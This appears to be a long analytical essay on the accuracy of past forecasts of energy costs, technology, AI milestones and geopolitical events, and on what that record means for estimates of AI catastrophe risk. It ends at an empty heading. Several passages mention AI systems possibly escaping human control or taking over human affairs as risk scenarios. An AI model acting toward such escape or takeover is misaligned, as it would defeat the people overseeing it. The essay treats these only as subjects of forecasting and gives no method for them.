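Experts surveyed in 2015 overestimated the future cost of wind power. They gave a central estimate and a low one, with only a 10% chance that the true cost would be lower than the low one. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) shows that by 2019 or 2020 actual costs had fallen below even the low estimate. Over five years, the cost of onshore wind fell two to four times as fast with each doubling of production as it had over the long term. The researchers suggest that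 competitive auctions, bigger turbines and low interest rates contributed. When they surveyed experts again in 2020, the new cost forecasts were about half the old ones.

The 2015 experts' errors may be closer to one failure than to dozens of independent ones, because the experts were all looking at the same industry and all failed to anticipate the same few developments. The six technologies in Meng and colleagues' comparison aren't fully independent either, since they belong to related industries and the comparison covers a single period. AI forecasters also share information, so averaging their answers won't remove an error that most of them make.

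Energy costs are weak evidence that AI forecasters should assume technology moves faster than experts expect. Verdolini, one of Meng's co-authors, says in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that it remains to be seen whether costs will keep falling faster than forecast. However, *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

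Other technology forecasts have been too optimistic. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the "breakthrough technologies" chosen by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four had reached annual sales above $10 billion, compared with eight technologies the magazine had not chosen. Extending the cost curve of an established product and picking breakthrough technologies lead to different errors, and AI forecasting involves some of both. Even if AI progressed faster than experts expect, catastrophe would not necessarily be more likely, because safety techniques might improve faster too.

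Experts may forecast costs better when they are asked about a technology's traits rather than its cost. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts in 2024 how complex each component of a technology was and how much it had to be customised. They converted the answers into rates of cost reduction, using the past rates of technologies with similar traits. For solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, although wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones. The method also needs cost records from older technologies, and no comparable record of past AI catastrophes exists.

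### Why most old technology forecasts can't be scored

Since the 1960s, panels and think tanks have also published many forecasts about computers, medicine, transport and much else, often for decades ahead. These forecasts are a natural candidate for an AI error record. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from these old forecasts.

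Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. The forecast came true in 1997 if chess is the standard, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion that year, but it was much too early by a broader standard. Another forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how often a reliable forecast could be wrong.

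Even a precisely worded forecast can't be checked for calibration unless it states its uncertainty. A forecast from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the error was 3% or 4%. That is a respectable result for 20 years ahead, but the forecast gave no range, so nobody can divide the error by a stated uncertainty. The true figure would have been comfortably inside a range of 5.5 to 7 billion, but well outside a range of 6.3 to 6.4 billion. Similarly, someone who gets half of their predictions of events right is well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident.

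Sometimes the actual outcome is also missing from the record. One forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year, and it was somewhat unclear what counts as a city.

Muehlhauser also points out that long-range forecasters usually had little reason to try hard. Most exercises had no plan for checking the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known ones ever checked them. Most also lacked a simple forecast for comparison, such as a continuation of the trend, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy.

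Open Philanthropy commissioned a study from researchers who had scored an earlier collection of forecasts. In it, Mullins (2018) treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. This allowed a forecast to be scored as approximately right, but it led to odd verdicts on forecasts that weren't about timing. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from the scores, though he thinks others could rescore the collected forecasts with a better method.

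This is a serious loss for anyone correcting AI risk estimates. The old panels were made up of experts judging new technology decades ahead, with little prospect of anyone checking them, so they resemble today's AI forecasters more than the UN's demographers do. The forecasts that can be scored come mainly from official bodies that publish figures every few years about things governments already measure.

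### How well does this record fit AI risk?

The main argument for using this record is that the forecasters were trying to predict human behaviour. Their large misses came from migration, legislation, a financial crisis, a pandemic and new ways of drilling for gas. An estimate of AI risk for 2050 or 2100 has to allow for similar events, such as a change in regulation, a collapse in investment or a new training method. An analyst who had to choose between a u of 1 and a u of 3 for a long-range AI forecast would therefore have a strong reason to choose 3, though that 3 is itself very uncertain.

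However, the quantities in these forecasts mostly change smoothly, and forecasters had long data series to start from. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six simple formulas on the costs and production of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Kaack and colleagues found that assuming no change from the latest value gave better forecasts than the EIA's reference case for 10 of the 18 energy quantities. AI catastrophe has no such fallback, because "no change" means that it doesn't happen, which many people would dispute.

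Researchers also tend to study technologies that suit this kind of work. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* covers eight technologies, chosen partly because consistent data existed for at least five years in at least five countries. This criterion excludes technologies that failed early or are too new to have such data. The error record therefore comes from more predictable technologies, and errors on genuinely new developments are probably larger.

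Shlyakhter had no record of past sea-level forecasts when he corrected an estimate of the probability of an extreme rise in sea level. He borrowed the u of 1 from physics and called it a lower estimate. With that value, the chance of a rise of more than 150 centimetres by 2050 came to 1.8%, or 3,400 times the figure from the bell curve. But sea level depends on a chain that runs from population to energy production, carbon dioxide emissions and warming, and he had found a u of 3 for population and energy. Using 3 in his model would have raised the chance to nearly 10%.

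Many arguments about AI risk are also chains. The early links are often quantities, such as the price of computing power or how much companies spend on it. Like energy costs, these have data series and respond to policy and investment, so the projection record suits them well. It is far less informative about the later links, such as whether a very capable system would try to escape human control and whether people would stop it in time.

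## How have forecasts of AI milestones turned out?

Forecasts about AI are the most obvious place to look for an error record, because they share a subject with AI risk estimates and often come from the same people. They predict whether an AI system will reach a milestone, such as winning a medal in a mathematics contest, by a certain date. Until about 2021, though, most of them were about the arrival of human-level AI, a milestone that nobody has defined well.

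### Predictions of human-level AI

Early AI researchers are famous for expecting too much too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, said in 1957 that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in 95 predictions made since 1950 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the median answer if the source was a group of experts. These years commonly differed by half a century. But about a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the date they were made. Fifteen had failed by 2012, and these had named dates about as far ahead as the rest.

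One popular explanation is that a date 20 years off is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but distant enough that nobody will prove them wrong during their career. Another is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which doesn't support the second explanation.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that any AI timeline needs far more uncertainty. Their data can't show how much more, because each prediction was reduced to a single year, without any range the predictor gave.

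Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts and non-experts predicted much the same dates, but this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset has no column for expertise, only one for how each predictor reached the date. In that column, 62 entries read "expert authority", which matches the number of experts in the paper. That label covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was based on an error.

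Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of the researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% had predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The data are very sparse, but they suggest that the people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) offers a guess that this kind of selection for optimism makes a group's median date around two decades earlier. Volunteering a prediction rather than answering a survey accounts for less than another decade.

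A 1972 survey supports the suspicion that the boldest early statements were unrepresentative. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence were roughly divided between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of their predictions had not yet been proved wrong. Armstrong's procedure counts a survey like this as one prediction, so 67 mostly cautious answers carry no more weight than one bold claim in a magazine.

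There is also a statistical reason to distrust the reputation for optimism. Until human-level AI exists, a prediction of when it will arrive can fail only by being too early. All 15 failures were therefore too early, and they would have been even if most predictors had guessed too late. A prediction of human-level AI in 2150 may be a century too late, but that error can't be counted until the AI arrives.

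### The XPT forecasts, scored in 2025

AI forecasts became much easier to score once people began predicting results on benchmarks, which are standard tests that give each AI system a numerical score. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted future scores on two hard benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the forecasters had given very low probability to progress as fast as what occurred on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They underestimated progress again when Steinhardt repeated the exercise.

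Accounts differ on which group did worst. According to that review, the superforecasters missed by the widest margin and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead says the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

The XPT makes superforecasters and experts easier to compare, because both groups answered the same questions in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

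The figures in brackets are the percentages converted to the scale of the earlier records. Each is the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeded the middle of the forecast, assuming that the forecast follows a bell curve and that the percentage is the chance of a result at least that good.

| Result by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% (1.3) | 21.4% (0.8) |
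| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% (1.5) | 25% (0.7) |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% (0.8) | 43.5% (0.2) |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% (2.0) | 8.6% (1.4) |
| Average | 9.7% (1.4) | 24.6% (0.7) |

None of these misses is large by the standards of physics, where one in twenty of the deviations Shlyakhter studied exceeded four standard errors. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is barely a miss. But all eight figures are below 50%, so both groups expected less than happened every time. This is a reason to shift such forecasts upward more than to widen their ranges.

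But forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on clean technology. Both results would follow if specialists simply expect more progress in their own field, so the experts' better results on AI are weak evidence that they understood it better.

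The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

However, individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast didn't beat the trend rule either. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. A forecaster could therefore score well overall in this tournament and still do badly on the few questions where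 something dramatic happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate forecasters did not hold different views on catastrophe, as all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. More questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

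### A Millennium Prize problem

The LEAP panel began forecasting in mid-2025, so its members already knew how fast benchmark scores had been rising. One early question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for these seven mathematics problems in 2000, and people had already solved one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

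In September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Fox, 2026, *OpenAI claims breakthrough in 90-year-old maths problem*). This outcome alone is weak evidence that the panel's estimates were too low, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

The wording of the question also matters. A problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the waiting period. He will be right about 2027, even though OpenAI published its proposed solution in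 2026, because the Clay Institute can't decide before September 2028. The only earlier prize took more than seven years from publication, and a delay that long would make the answer for 2030 "no" too.

Mayland's 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median. The main reason was a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Many panelists who gave low figures either didn't mention the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. They argued that only one problem had been solved in 25 years, or that current AI could not produce the new concepts a solution would need. The first argument assumes that a base rate from a period when only people were working on the problems still applies. Anyone who uses the absence of past AI catastrophes as a base rate for future ones makes a similar assumption.

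Other forecasts of the same milestone look worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. That is about 28 years too late, and no waiting period explains the error. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. This question was stricter because it required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

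### Benchmarks and time horizons in 2026

Several milestones forecast for 2026 or later have also come early. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might each take a mathematics doctoral student several days. In Murphy and colleagues' survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. The best system reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, who sits on the panel and had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

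The most closely watched measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

In April and May 2026, when the best 80% horizon of any system was 1.5 hours, the LEAP panel forecast the longest that any system would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the panel expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks. Todd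 had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October that forecast seemed on course.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's own November update, reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Its headline figure, up to 27 hours for public models, is a 50% horizon, so it isn't comparable with the panel's 80% forecasts, but it can be used to check a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR.

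In January 2026 the best 50% horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later a new model scored about 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. But the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the median and well inside the range of 15 to 40 hours. METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime, so the two figures are not on quite the same scale, but the forecast still looked fairly accurate by then.

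Even that is uncertain, because METR's measurements are imprecise. In March, the 95% interval around the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The 27 hours could then be anything from about 12 to 62, a wider range than Cotra's forecast. Few AI milestones would meet Shlyakhter's requirement that the later value be four times as precise as the earlier one, though forecasts of the doubling time come closest.

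A similar problem affects the milestone of AI matching superforecasters at forecasting. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity in July 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute compared constantly improving AI systems with people who made their forecasts in 2024. A contest against live opponents avoids this objection. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be significant. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. A forecast of parity in 2026 was roughly right, but the exact date depends on which comparison one accepts.

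### Ten forecasts with probabilities attached

Cotra also made ten forecasts suited to testing calibration. In each of five areas, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra's blog, reviewed the forecasts in mid-August with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task given 80% | Status in August | Task given 20% | Status in August |
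|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a strong player's first 50 hours of Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game | Not done |
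| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The outcome of the forecast about the mathematics paper is ambiguous because AI had proved new results but might not have been able to explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra thought the forecast had failed "in spirit".

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than forecast, but the probabilities in the ten forecasts look well calibrated. If they were perfectly calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by the end of December. By August, two or three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones were done, and another easier task was close. Ten forecasts can't establish much, but these give no sign that the stated probabilities need a large correction.

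Forecast accuracy also differed by area, so one correction may not suit all AI forecasts. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. METR's November results show the same contrast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI systems were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, and this has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding.

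Forecasters prefer questions with checkable answers so that they can score their forecasts. Cotra notes that tasks that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI, so a record of such tasks will exaggerate how far forecasters underestimate AI in general. Forecasters have done better on AI's broader effects. Most expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and Todd says none has appeared.

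### Too early, then too late

The older predictions erred by expecting milestones too early, while the benchmark forecasts since 2021 mostly erred by expecting them too late. A forecaster who had learned from the older predictions and moved every date later would have done even worse on the recent benchmarks. Widening the range in both directions, unlike shifting it, would have helped in both periods. Kaack and colleagues found much the same for energy forecasts.

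Recent errors have not all gone in the same direction either. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and four of the five it had settled by September had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its sample leans towards extreme predictions. The heads of AI companies did better in Todd's comparison, where events they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

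Careful forecasters have also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having thought it plausible that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. It didn't, and Greenblatt found that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than before. Progress became much faster within months, so anyone who used this miss to adjust forecasts for 2026 would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

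Scoring forecasts before their closing dates biases the results toward underestimates of AI progress. AI has already passed the figure in a FrontierMath forecast for 2030, so that forecast can be counted as too low now. If AI were falling behind a 2030 forecast, we couldn't be certain the forecast was too high until 2030. The old predictions of human-level AI had the opposite bias, because they could only be shown to be overestimates. The XPT results are less open to this bias because the questions had reached their planned dates.

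Forecasters also learn from their errors, so a correction based on old errors can become obsolete. In 2022 superforecasters expected less of AI than experts did. By spring 2026 their median date for AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years before the experts' median. On average, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Correcting today's superforecasters for the errors of 2022 would repeat an adjustment they have already made.

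Todd, who also adjusted, gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and so forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and forecast more accurately afterwards. Other forecasters may still be making them, and if so, it is reasonable to move their dates earlier.

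### Many misses, few causes

Many AI milestones arrived earlier than forecast, most of them for the same reason. The same few companies improved the same kind of system, using similar methods, and its scores rose on almost everything at once. Anyone who underestimated those improvements was bound to be wrong about MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Navier–Stokes problem, so these forecasting errors are not independent.

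The strength of the XPT evidence depends on whether its four AI results are independent. On average, they lay 1.4 standard deviations above the middle of the superforecasters' forecasts. If the four were independent, a well-calibrated group would see an average that high only about once in 400 tries, which would be strong evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress. If all four are really one surprise, the chance is about one in 12. For the experts, the chance is about one in 15 if the results are independent and more than one in five if they are one surprise, which would be no evidence that the experts expected too little.

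The truth lies somewhere in between. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent cases as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 20 milestones and a correlation of 0.5, it comes to 1.9. Adding a thousand more milestones would never raise it above 2. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but 0.5 doesn't seem high for benchmarks that the same systems take in the same year.

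Progress since late 2025 may have an even narrower cause, which is AI's own contribution to AI research. METR examined how much AI is speeding up this research at Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably accounts for most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). If so, people whose forecasts missed several milestones in 2026 may have made a single mistake by leaving out this feedback. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

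Early researchers expected human-level AI too soon, and forecasters in the 2020s expected too little from larger models and then from AI-assisted research. These errors amount to perhaps two or three cases, compared with thousands of largely unrelated errors in physics. Two or three cases are far too few to estimate a widening factor like Shlyakhter's u.

### From dates to dangers

A milestone forecast concerns what AI can do, whereas a risk estimate also depends on what people do with it and how well they control it. Forecasters who are wrong about milestones therefore need not be wrong in the same direction about risk. In 1972, Michie reported the views of computer scientists on both. About half thought the risk of machines taking over human affairs was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial. After more than 50 years of progress in AI, it is still unclear which group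 was right.

One study, by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), connects a capability to a danger. It surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters, who thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had said that AI would not reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. Their own reasoning therefore implies that the danger rose about five years before they expected. Only the date forecast can be checked so far, because the multiplier of two to five is still a judgment that an epidemic, or several years without one, would barely test.

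The LEAP estimates give a rough idea of how much an error in forecasting AI capabilities could change an estimate of catastrophic risk. In 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues, the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress up to 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The panel later estimated the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If the risk under moderate progress is halfway between, at 6%, the overall risk is also about 6%. Someone who became certain of rapid progress because of the events of 2026 would raise that estimate to 10%.

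On these figures, even the largest possible correction for underestimating AI would not double the risk. In the XPT, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster gave probabilities of extinction that differed by a factor of about eight. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about something other than the speed of progress up to 2030, such as how hard it is to control a very capable system, and no milestone forecast has tested anyone's judgment on that.

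Cotra's January forecasts also included probabilities for much more extreme developments, such as AI taking over AI research entirely. After finding that ordinary milestones were arriving earlier than forecast, Cotra chose not to automatically raise those probabilities, partly because the ordinary milestones, unlike the extreme ones, had been chosen for being easy to specify.

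## How have geopolitical forecasts turned out?

Geopolitical forecasters try to predict what governments, companies and armies will do, which partly determines whether a more capable AI leads to a catastrophe. Like AI risk estimators, they put probabilities on yes-or-no events, so analysts can check their calibration only over many forecasts.

The comparison has revealed two faults in political experts' forecasts, which call for opposite corrections to a small probability. Overconfident forecasters give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, so their 3% forecasts should go up. Pessimistic forecasters give bad events too high a probability, so their 3% forecasts of such events should go down.

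### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from people who comment or advise on politics for a living. *Probability Calibration*, an online guide to forecasting, puts the total at roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 academics, government analysts and journalists over 20 years. The questions covered topics such as changes of leader, policy shifts and economic growth, mostly one, three or five years ahead. The experts answered some questions in their own field and some outside it.

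Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts were overconfident. Too many events they had called impossible happened, and too many they had called certain did not. Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields, and they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates. Accuracy also declined the further ahead they forecast. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the conclusion, common among commentators, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. They add that the book had no direct evidence on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

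From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament on hundreds of geopolitical questions, most of which closed within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year "superforecasters". Superforecasters were well calibrated on these questions, though they later underestimated progress in AI. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that, for short-range forecasts, training forecasters improved accuracy by 8–12% and selecting superforecasters improved it by 25–40%.

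Some professional forecasters are underconfident. In 1,514 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports, analysts distinguished likely from unlikely events very well, but their probabilities were less extreme than that skill justified, so moving them further towards the middle would have made them less accurate. The analysts were most underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. The overconfidence of Tetlock's original experts therefore doesn't hold for all political forecasters, and anyone who applies it to AI has to argue that AI risk estimators resemble those experts more than they resemble superforecasters or intelligence analysts.

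### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock also asked a few people about events 10 and 25 years ahead. Hardly anyone expected to find skill that far ahead, so this was a minor part of his research. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then compared the forecasts with what had happened.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this up with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation. Participants counted as specialists if they had worked on the subject, which in 1997 meant having written about it. There were 4 proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, when there were also 9 border specialists.

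| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates that became declared nuclear powers | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Average forecast, compared with that share | 2 points too high | about right | 6 points too high |
| Share of border changes that happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Average forecast, compared with that share | 3 points too low | 1 point too low | 3 points too low |

Over 25 years, forecasters overestimated proliferation by about half and underestimated border change by about an eighth. Tetlock and colleagues call the 25-year error on borders statistically insignificant, but the 95% interval in their table runs from 1 to 5 points, which excludes zero. That interval reflects how much the forecasters differed from one another and doesn't account for other ways history could have gone.

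The 12% for proliferation comes from five positive outcomes among 42 questions, all involving three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups answered questions about them. India and Pakistan tested within weeks of each other in 1998, so even these three cases were not independent. Iran was a near miss, and specialists had given it an average of 52% over 25 years. If Iran had tested a weapon by 2013, the share would have been 7 in 42, or 17%, and most of the apparent overestimate would have disappeared. An analyst who lowered an AI risk forecast because of this record would therefore be relying on the outcome in one country.

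The same forecasters erred in opposite directions on two subjects, though neither error was large. Applying the same shift to all their geopolitical forecasts would have improved those on one subject and worsened those on the other.

The forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues studied were well calibrated by the usual measure, which groups forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with how often its events happened. The scores imply a typical gap of about five percentage points. However, that figure mostly reflects forecasts of zero, which are easy to get right for countries like Sweden. Forecasts above 50% are more informative. When specialists thought a country would probably acquire nuclear weapons, they were wrong in 15 of 66 cases, compared with 37 of 83 for the other participants. On borders, both groups were wrong about a quarter of the time.

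### Where expertise helped

The specialists' advantage on proliferation was mainly in distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measure this in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* by comparing a forecast for a country that went nuclear with one for a country that did not, and counting how often the first was higher. For specialists, it was higher 98% of the time over five years and 97% over 25 years. For the other forecasters, the figure fell from 93% to 89%. Specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance of going nuclear and Iraq 37%, while the others gave them 51% and 49%.

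Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, with both groups scoring 86% over five years and 75% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps where causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone knows them. Building a bomb requires particular materials, skills and motives, and a specialist can check for each of them. Borders change for many reasons that differ from place to place. An AI catastrophe looks more like a border change in this respect, because researchers have no past AI catastrophes to show them which conditions matter.

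Participants also tended to raise their estimates too slowly as the period lengthened. If the risk stays constant and each period is independent, the chance of at least one event over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

where f is the chance in a single period. A 10% chance in five years becomes 41% in 25. Most people who gave a five-year probability of 10% or more gave later figures below what this formula implies, and the proliferation specialists came closest to it. The risk need not be constant, of course, and few people expect AI risk to be. But anyone who has thought hard about the risk by 2030 and then stretched the answer to 2100 may have stretched it too little.

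### How coarse the answers were

Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Some complained, and the organisers told them to answer zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. On this scale, the XPT's median AI expert and median superforecaster would both have answered zero about human extinction. The study can therefore show whether people confuse a 10% risk with a 30% one, but it can't test the smaller differences that divide most AI forecasters.

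Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that the samples were small, the test of expertise was crude, and participants rushed through dozens of countries in about an hour. To give long-range forecasters a fair chance, they chose subjects that change slowly, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years. They describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history", and they value the study for starting a discussion rather than settling one.

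### Twenty-five years without a nuclear war

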